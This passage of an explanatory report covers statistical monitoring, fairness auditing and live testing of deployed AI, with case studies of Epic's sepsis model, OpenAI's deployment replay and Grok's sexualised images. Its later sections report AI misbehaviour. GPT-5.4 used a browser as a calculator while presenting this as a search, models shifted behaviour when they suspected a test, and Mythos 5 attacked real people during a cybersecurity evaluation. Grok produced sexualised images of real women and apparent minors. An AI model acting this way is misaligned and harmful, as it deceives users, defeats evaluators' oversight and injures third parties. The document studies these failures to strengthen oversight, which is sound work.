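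The gambler has to choose *λ* before she sees the next case, and a poor choice can lose her money even when the harm rate is above the limit. Suppose she expects the rate to reach 5% and sets *λ* at about 4. Each harmful case then multiplies her money by five, but each harmless case takes 4% of it. If the true rate is 2%, twice the limit, she loses money in the long run and the alarm may never come. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, allow *λ* to change from case to case. The false-alarm limit still holds as long as each bet depends only on past data and is small enough that she can't go bankrupt.

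A fixed bet is also slow to detect a change that follows a good start. After 1,000 cases at the tolerated rate, the gambler typically has about 4 cents left. If the rate then doubles, she needs about 1,560 more cases to reach $20. Starting a new bet at every case and following whichever gambler is richest reduces this delay. This method is the cumulative-sum chart on a different scale, with $20 corresponding to a threshold of about 4.3. But restarting weakens the guarantee, as Podkopaev and Ramdas explain. It no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, and ensures only that the average time to one is at least 1/*α*, or 20 observations. The true average in this example is several thousand cases, but that isn't guaranteed.

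### Fast detection or few false alarms

The table compares the two methods when the rate is already 2% on the day they start.

| Method | Average cases before a true alarm | False alarms if the rate stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | About 540 | One in about 5,000 cases |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | About 710 | One in nearly 12,000 cases |
| Betting, *α* = 5% | About 765 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |
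| Betting, *α* = 1% | About 1,180 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one |

If the reviewers check 30 of the hospital's 90 unflagged patients a day, the 5% betting test takes about 26 days to detect the change. In that time, the model misses about 23 more patients than the limit allows. If the reviewers check all 90, the test takes about nine days, and the model misses about eight more patients than the limit allows. Hiring more reviewers can therefore speed up detection without raising the risk of false alarms.

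Larger changes take fewer cases to detect. If the rate rose to 3%, the same bet would need only about 270 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) reports the same pattern for a model's average error, where larger increases have a shorter expected detection delay.

The right setting depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. If someone reads 50 records in response, the hospital can tolerate a false alarm every two months, but if the alarm switches the model off, a false one could harm patients.

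### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Many monitoring tools raise an alarm when a model's inputs change, such as when a hospital starts admitting older patients. The alarm is unnecessary if the model has not become less accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the model's average error has increased. They calculate an upper bound on the error from data collected before deployment, and a lower bound on the error in use that stays valid however often it is checked. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

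One experiment tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits on distorted ones. Shifting the digits sideways was arguably the least serious distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently pushed the network's error above the tolerance. People's guesses about which changes are harmless are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the error.

When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, which responds slowly to recent changes. If a model has an error rate of 1% for 10,000 cases and 2% from then on, the running average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 1.5%. A hospital that wants to know the error rate for this month's patients should restart the average regularly or use a method designed to detect recent changes.

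An alarm is also more useful if it shows what kind of repair is needed. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so a model's forecasts can be too low overall even though it still ranks borrowers correctly. To test the ranking separately, Xu takes each month's number of early repayments as given and checks only whether they occurred among the loans with higher scores.

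In data from 2016 onward, the monitor for the overall level first raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The link between scores and repayments never fell below the limit Xu had set in advance for either model, but a more sensitive test found that it had weakened for the unchanged model by April 2018. A bank in this position would need to correct the level of its forecasts soon, but rebuilding the model would be less urgent.

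Xu also examined the area under the curve (AUC), which many banks put on their dashboards. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random case that had the outcome higher than a random case that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Simulations in which the link between scores and repayments never changed still reproduced 70% of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUC (95% interval 48% to 100%). A manager who investigated every dip would therefore mostly find noise and changes in the mix of loans.

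### Alarms that never stop

The guarantees depend on assumptions that real data can break. Suppose the hospital's rate of missed patients is 2% every January and far below 1% every July. The yearly average may be acceptable, but a test against a constant 1% limit can still raise an alarm in winter. The mathematics is correct, but the hospital needed to test the yearly average instead.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports an extreme case from real forecasting data. An anytime-valid test kept raising alarms because the data didn't meet its assumptions, and the automatic response to those alarms did damage. In a replay of the same data, detectors designed to limit how often false alarms occur still raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested, so switching to another kind of detector would not have solved the problem. The paper recommends running the installed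 software on clean data and publishing the number of alarms alongside any theoretical guarantee. A hospital could easily do this with last year's records before connecting an alarm to anything important. The paper also finds that current methods lack a response policy that limits the harm from a wrong alarm.

### Late and missing outcomes

All these tests require data on whether each case was harmful. The bank may wait two years to learn whether a borrower will default, so even a perfect test of defaults would raise its alarm long after the bank had made the bad loans. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can process outcomes in delayed batches, but it can't shorten the delay.

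Bad outcomes can also become known before good ones. A borrower can default in the third month, but a loan repaid on schedule isn't fully repaid until the end of its term. Suppose that after three months, 10 out of 1,000 borrowers have defaulted and 40 have repaid early. A test that used only the finished loans would give a default rate of 20%. The bank can avoid this by defining the outcome as default within 12 months and entering every loan into the test on its first anniversary.

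Meanwhile, the bank can monitor a proxy, such as payments more than 60 days late. But the proxy may stop tracking the outcome just when the bank needs it most. If the bank offers payment holidays during a recession, for example, late payments may fall while eventual defaults rise. The bank should therefore keep checking old proxy results against outcomes as the outcomes arrive. Repeated testing raises the risk of false alarms for proxies too. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which proposes proxy monitoring for risk decisions of this kind, recommends anytime-valid tests but uses simple thresholds in its own evaluation.

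Sometimes outcomes are missing because checking them is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many labels made by another model. Suppose a language model marks 3% of 15,000 chatbot answers as harmful. On a separate 1,000 answers that people have also checked, the language model marks 2.8% as harmful and the people mark 1.8%. The language model's rate is one percentage point too high on the checked answers, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 2%. The corrected estimate is right on average however inaccurate the language model is, but a less accurate model makes it noisier.

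Zhang and colleagues tested this on a question-answering model whose questions became harder partway through. They had 15 unlabelled answers for every human label. The error passed the permitted level at step 280. A monitor that used only the human labels raised its alarm at around step 530, and the combined method did so at around step 500. With the best labelling model and an improved setting, the combined method raised its alarm at about step 450, which cut the delay by about a third compared with using human labels alone. In a separate test on images, a monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The gains are useful but modest, and the standard setting in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most hospitals would want.

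Refused loans have no repayment outcome, so a test on approved loans can detect that the bank is lending to too many people who default, but not that it has started refusing people who would have repaid.

### Testing fairness while a system runs

The betting method also works for comparisons between groups. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, take one decision from each of two groups in every round. If *Y*0 and *Y*1 are the two decisions, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

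1 + *λ*(*Y*0 − *Y*1)

The game is fair if both groups have the same approval rate. Otherwise, the bettor can learn from past rounds which group to bet on and how much to bet. If the data include only applicants who would have repaid, the test checks for equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who deserve approval.

Detection time depends mostly on the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of three percentage points takes at least four times as many rounds to find as a gap of six. Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with a conventional one on credit, census and insurance data. When they repeated the conventional test without correcting for the number of looks, it was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate of around 50% or more. With a correction, it was usually slower. Their method can also use data collected for another purpose, provided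 the auditor knows how likely each person was to be included.

Exact equality is often too strict a standard, so the auditor can set a tolerance and test only for larger gaps. A regulator may also want to know how big the gap is, which an alarm alone doesn't show. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of bias after every decision, with an error margin that can hold at all times at once.

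Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated looks do. An auditor who follows 20 groups and wants a total false-alarm chance of 5% can allow each group 0.25%, which raises the alarm threshold from $20 to $400. In the earlier example, this only doubles the number of cases needed, from about 765 to about 1,530, because wealth grows exponentially. Small groups are a bigger obstacle. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a random sample needs about 76,000 patients to include 1,530 from that group. The hospital would do much better to check a larger share of patients from small groups.

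Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy (2023), in *Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement*, describe how AVOIR, the tool that confirmed both sides' claims about COMPAS, handles groups of unequal size. The auditor writes a fairness rule as a short formula, such as the four-fifths rule in American employment regulation, under which one group's selection rate must be at least 80% of another's. AVOIR then divides the permitted error between the parts of the formula to reach a verdict as early as possible. In a hypothetical case with 1,550 decisions about one group and 310 about another, an unequal split of the error gives a verdict when an equal split does not. AVOIR also shows which part of the formula caused a failure, so the auditor can see whether one group's rate fell or the other's rose.

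Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and sizes each set so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The sets can meet that rate overall but miss it for a minority. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adjusts the sets until the gap between groups is below a chosen limit. The method needs people's group membership in the data used to adjust the sets, but not when the system makes a new prediction, which suits lenders that don't collect ethnicity on their application forms. It assumes that the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift breaks that assumption, so the guarantee can fail unnoticed in a deployed system unless someone also tests for drift.

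### Auditing as a watch on constraints

At the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, Vadlamani and colleagues proposed extending this approach to auditing in general. An auditor would write each desired property of a system as a constraint, such as a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. Software would keep estimating the risk that the system is violating the constraint, and people would step in when that risk is too high. The findings would go to the developers, and the audit would succeed if the next version of the model passed.

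The proposal has three advantages over an annual inspection. It sets an explicit standard, puts a number on the uncertainty, and can reveal a violation within weeks. Vadlamani and colleagues note that it also helps when one AI model audits another, because it counts the auditing model's mistakes as part of the uncertainty.

Its main limit is that it checks only the constraints somebody has specified. The hospital's test for missed patients would not have raised an alarm while patients on the ward upstairs waited for pain relief, because no constraint covered them. For safety, where trusted specifications are scarce, Vadlamani and colleagues suggest borrowing from fields such as finance and environmental law. That would help with known kinds of harm. To find other kinds, the hospital still needs people to read complaints, search its records, and turn what they find into new constraints.

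### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems' sepsis model, one of the best-known failures in deployed medical AI, shows what can go wrong when a constraint is missing. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018 to score hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

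In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 University of Michigan patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model identified 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

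Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define who had sepsis and when it began, a definition the researchers considered imprecise and of little use to doctors. Later studies elsewhere gave mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (good) across external validations.

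A monitor that compared the model's monthly accuracy with its accuracy at launch might never have raised an alarm, since the model may have been poor from the first day. A fixed standard would have worked better. Suppose Michigan had required the model to catch at least 60% of sepsis cases. With a well-chosen bet, a test at the 5% level would have needed about 20 sepsis cases on average to detect that a model caught only 33%. At the rates in the study, the hospital saw that many in under three days, although confirming the diagnoses would have taken longer. The number of cases needed therefore doesn't explain why the problem wasn't discovered until 2021. A hospital also needed to set a standard, agree on what counted as sepsis and check the outcomes.

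Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise its score after a doctor had begun treatment. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had switched to the new version while the old one kept running in the background.

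| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but its performance still varied widely. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The evaluation also excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable.

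As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues observe that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them locally, and they urge hospitals to carry out that validation. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* says that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI in medicine. The same is probably true for a model that misses patients without anyone noticing.

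Even the 2026 results may be too favourable, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The rate of recorded sepsis stayed level after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts reduced deaths.

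## Testing a system while it is in service

A running record contains only the cases users happened to bring. The bank's log holds thousands of loan applications, but perhaps no two that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity. A chatbot's log may include nobody who asked in Welsh about an overdose. People also adapt to a system. Applicants who expect a refusal stop applying, so the log can have the fewest cases where the problem is worst. An assessor who needs the missing cases has to create them or collect them elsewhere.

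### Six methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Must the operator cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Logged inputs from past use | A new version's answers to them | Yes, if the logs are private |
| Silent running | Live inputs, copied to a second version | Two outputs for each case, only one of which takes effect | Yes |
| Paired inputs | Invented cases that differ in one attribute | Any difference between the two outputs | Only if the public can't use the system |
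| Automated accounts | The scripted behaviour of an invented user | What the service shows that user | No, but it may block the accounts |
| Collecting public outputs | A search of what the system has posted | A sample of real outputs | No, but it can restrict access to the data |
| Donated data | Volunteers' own histories | What real people saw | Usually not |

Replay takes few resources and is safe, because nobody receives the new answers. It works well for a credit model, which reads a form once and gives a score. It works less well for conversations and agents, because everything in the log after the first changed answer is out of date. If a new version of the trip agent asks the customer a question that the old one didn't ask, the log contains no reply. The Friday seat that the old version found may also be gone.

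Silent running, which engineers call shadow deployment, avoids stale inputs because both versions receive the same case at the same moment. Suppose a hospital runs a new model silently for a month, and it flags 60 patients whom the old model doesn't. Because the new alarm didn't affect treatment, the hospital can find out how many of the 60 got worse without it, but not how nurses would have responded to it. The hospital also has to decide beforehand whether anyone will look at the silent flags. A patient may come to harm if a warning goes unread, but staff who read the warnings may change patients' treatment, which would bias the comparison.

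Paired inputs can isolate the effect of one attribute. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs of job applications to a language model that screens candidates. The two applications in each pair differ only in whether the name suggests a white or a Black applicant. The model accepts both in 600 pairs and rejects both in 340. In 45 pairs it accepts only the white applicant, and in 15 only the Black applicant. The acceptance rates are 64.5% and 61.5%, a gap that chance could easily produce between two unrelated groups of 1,000 people.

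The pairing makes the evidence much stronger, because only the 60 split decisions matter. A language model may answer the same application differently on two occasions, so some splits would occur even if it ignored the name. Those splits should favour each group about equally, however, and a division as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur less than once in 7,000 such audits. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same application, so a single split decision would show that the name mattered.

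Because the paired applications differ only in the applicant's name, the test will not detect whether the model penalises postcodes or schools that Black applicants more often come from. A name can also suggest age or social class, so the auditor needs several names for each group.

Automated accounts, or sock puppets, are useful for testing systems that respond to a user's history. An auditor might create 100 accounts on a video platform, have half of them watch dieting videos for a week, and then compare the recommendations the two groups receive. The result shows how the platform responds to that behaviour, but not how many real users behave that way. The platform may also recognise the accounts as automated and treat them differently.

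People can run similar tests by hand. *Grok and @grok on X*, Common Sense Media's risk assessment of xAI's chatbot, found that Grok's safeguards failed even in Kids Mode. In extended conversations, a companion character meant for teenagers began to reply in the voices of the adult companions. A test that used only single messages would probably have missed this.

Public outputs and donated data both come from real use. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that data from real people are more realistic than data from simulated users, and that a sounder audit is harder for a company to dispute. Donors, however, are self-selected. People who distrust a platform may be more willing to take part, while people it has harmed may not want to share what they saw. Collecting public outputs doesn't depend on volunteers, but it misses private activity and anything deleted before the auditor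 collects it.

### Replaying real conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation only up to that message and have an unreleased model write the next answer. Software then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, and a grading model counts the known kinds, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers use the rate in the replayed conversations to forecast the rate after release, then check the forecast by running the same grading model on real traffic.

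The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and excluded conversations with business customers, conversations with attached files, and conversations with users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the production figures, although they had changed the method slightly after the model's release.

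Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across several GPT-5 releases, there were 13 cases in which a kind of misbehaviour covered by OpenAI's older tests became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. The older tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

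Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay where it had been under the previous model. Replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score was no better. Many rates changed little between the previous model and GPT-5.4, which made "no change" a good guess. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which is when a company most needs a warning, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

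The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model was the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the test set-up, which turned out to account for most of the error. With a perfect set-up, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

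Searching replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. A few examples are enough to find a new behaviour, but predicting how often it will occur requires conditions that closely match real use.

The conditions of real use are harder to reproduce when the system is an agent. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, but it can't do its normal job without working tools. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past responses from real tools and read-only access to some services. A judge model compared real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing.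 Without the extra information, the judge made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In OpenAI's test, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to decide what to investigate, but not to certify a rate.

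Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The chatbot with 10 million uses a day would produce that failure about once a day.

### Models that suspect a test

A test result is informative only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Language models can also recognise tests, without being programmed to. Oversight during use is becoming harder as well. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 2, 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, judging by the institute's pre-release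 tests.

A model that suspects it is being tested may or may not act on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic looked for internal signs that a belief about being tested had shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for another recent model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the results for the change in behaviour. OpenAI researchers say that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

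When a model suspects that it is being tested, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

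Replayed conversations lack many of the cues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved people who were informally testing ChatGPT or wanted help with school assignments.

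This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 does not distinguish replay from ordinary use. But GPT-5.2 is now several versions old, and a more capable model might detect details that it missed.

Testing with realistic inputs also has other limits. The graders may need to read a model's reasoning to recognise deception, so a model whose reasoning is misleading could pass. Last month's conversations can't show what people will ask once a new tool arrives. Some harms result from a pattern of use over time and don't appear in any single answer. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of people who come to rely too heavily on a chatbot. It recommends field tests in which people use a system in a realistic setting and then explain what they did and why. In a school, such tests could reveal whether teachers had begun to defer to a chatbot's judgement, even if every answer it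 gave was correct.

### Counting the images Grok made

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, which has an account there, to undress people in photographs. Anyone could reply to a woman's picture, ask Grok to put her in a bikini and have it post the result publicly. Because the images were public, outsiders could count them without help from xAI, which makes Grok and owns X.

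Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, made the first large count. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1, collected without filtering by content. Google's Gemini model labelled the apparent gender and age of any people in each image, and whether they wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. By these labels, 53% of the images showed minimal attire, and 81% of the people shown that way appeared to be women. A hand check of 100 images gave consistent results, but a check of that size can confirm a figure near 50% only to within about ten percentage points.

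About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Bouchaud doesn't claim that the findings apply beyond the images collected. Only 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images, so a few heavy users could skew the percentages.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, then estimated a total. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from December 29. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the definition it used, which covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. An AI tool helped to classify the images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with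 millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them met the definition, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaling up gives

12,995/20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

and, for children, 101/20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000.

The sampling error in the first figure is very small, about 30,000 images either way at the 95% level. The interval for images of children is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate is based on only 101 cases.

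Classification errors could matter more than sampling error. The Center reported an F1 score of 95% for its classifier. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that meet the definition, with sensitivity, the share of images meeting the definition that the classifier flags. The true total is the flagged total multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity, but neither can be worked out from the F1 score alone. A score of 95% is compatible with 90.5% precision and perfect sensitivity, or the reverse, so the true total could be anywhere from 2.7 million to 3.3 million, a range ten times as wide as the sampling error. The single score also doesn't show how well the classifier recognised children.

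The definition matters at least as much. The Center didn't examine users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures Grok generated from written descriptions. If a fifth of the flagged images were harmless beach scenes of invented people, the number of concerning images would be 600,000 lower. In Bouchaud's separate sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, about 95% were replies, nearly always to somebody else's post, which gives some indirect evidence about consent. But the sample covers all uses of Grok, not just image requests, which made up about a quarter or more of the posts.

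Two other counts used narrower definitions. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how The New York Times used two AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports researcher Genevieve Oh's analysis of a single day.

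| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 24 hours in early January | 160,000 |
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | December 31 to January 8 | At least 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 11 days from December 29 | 270,000 |

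The counts agree well enough to establish the scale, but none of them shows how many different women were affected or what happened to them afterwards. The Times also reported that Grok's total output rose from about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk promoted the feature on December 31 to 4.4 million in the next nine.

X first restricted the feature to paying users, around January 9. About five days later it announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the measurement on January 13 and 14 and found minimal attire in under 10% of images, down from about half. But the mix of users had also changed, with verified users making 22% of the images before the first restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of new filters from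 the effect of excluding non-paying users.

A fall in one category can also hide a change in what people ask for. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit material. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X.

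Regulators acted before most of the counts existed. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, three days before AI Forensics published its first count. On January 8 the European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Four days later the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. The Times and the Center published their totals on January 22, after X had changed the feature, so those totals can't have caused the change, but they gave investigators a measure of the problem's scale. AI Forensics also passed material it suspected of showing minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation that reports such images. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and the EU has since banned image tools of this kind.

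### The risks of probing a live service

If an auditor asks a chatbot to undress a photograph of a real woman and it complies, the auditor has made another abusive image of her. Collecting images that other people requested avoids this, but the auditor still has copies. Bouchaud documented Grok's responses and did not publish the worst ones. Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and good intentions may not be a defence. Auditors who might come across such images should agree on a procedure with a lawyer and an authorised reporting body before they start collecting.

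Testers can reduce the harm by using invented people or consenting volunteers. This makes some comparisons less realistic, because a system may have special rules for celebrities. It is still better for most tests of whether a filter works, because the filter has to recognise the request rather than the person.

Tests on decision systems can harm people who never agreed to take part. An invented patient in the hospital's live queue could take a nurse away from a real patient, so the audit team should send its pairs to a copy of the model that can't raise an alarm. Fake job applications take up an employer's time, and automated accounts that click on videos can change what a platform recommends to other people. Agents need stricter limits because they can act on outside systems during the test, as Mythos 5 did.

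The auditors face risks too. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI auditing* that auditors without a contract with the company are vulnerable to retaliation and to attacks on their methods once they publish. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X for a report on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

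A service's terms of use may forbid automated collection or false accounts, and an auditor who breaks them can lose the account or the data, or be taken to court. An auditor can lower the risk by making only as many requests as the question requires, logging each one, and fixing the method in writing before the results come in. These steps also help the auditor defend the method, but they don't give an outside auditor any right to the data.

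## Establishing whether the system caused the effect

A live audit can establish how a system behaves, but establishing its impact also requires estimating the counterfactual, what would have happened without the system. If *Y*(1) is a person's outcome with the system and *Y*(0) is that person's outcome without it, the effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, so an assessor has to estimate the missing one using other people or an earlier period.

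A poor stand-in can reverse the answer. Suppose the hospital's model flags 1,000 patients and 10% of them get worse, compared with 1% of the patients it doesn't flag. The alarms appear to do harm. But the model picks out patients who are already sicker, and 30% of those it flagged would have got worse if no alarm had sounded. The gap of nine percentage points has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the alarms + gap that existed anyway

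9 = (10 − 30) + (30 − 1)

The alarms actually lowered the rate by 20 points. An assessor has to remove or estimate the second part of the gap before measuring the first.

### Four sources of comparison

The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without the system is to withhold it from a randomly chosen holdback group. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. The comparison still assumes that people with the system don't affect people without it, and that people don't drop out of one group faster than the other. It can also require many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in late transfers from 10 to 8 per 1,000 patients, the hospital would need about 35,000 patients in each group, or two years of its emergency admissions.

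If every ward will eventually get the system, the hospital can introduce it one ward at a time and use the wards still waiting as the comparison. Suppose late transfers fall from 30 to 22 per 1,000 on the first ward, and from 28 to 25 on a ward without the system. The effect is the difference between a fall of eight and a fall of three, or five fewer late transfers per 1,000. This assumes that both wards would have improved by the same amount without the system, which is reasonable if there are enough wards and their order is drawn by lot, but much less so if the keenest head nurse volunteers to go first.

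When a system acts only if a score reaches a threshold, an assessor can estimate its effect without a planned experiment by comparing people just below and just above the threshold. If an alarm sounds at scores of 60 and above, patients who score 59 and 60 are nearly the same, but only those who score 60 get an alarm. Risk rises with the score, so the assessor fits one line to the outcomes below 60 and another to those from 60 up, and measures the gap between the lines at 60. If the lower line predicts that 5.2% of patients at 60 would get worse and the upper line predicts 4.0%, the alarm prevents about 12 cases per 1,000 patients near the threshold. This estimate assumes that nothing else changes at 60. It would be wrong if the same score also triggered a move to another ward, or if doctors raised the scores of patients they were worried about to set off the alarm. It is also weak evidence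 of the alarm's effect on patients with much higher scores, such as 95.

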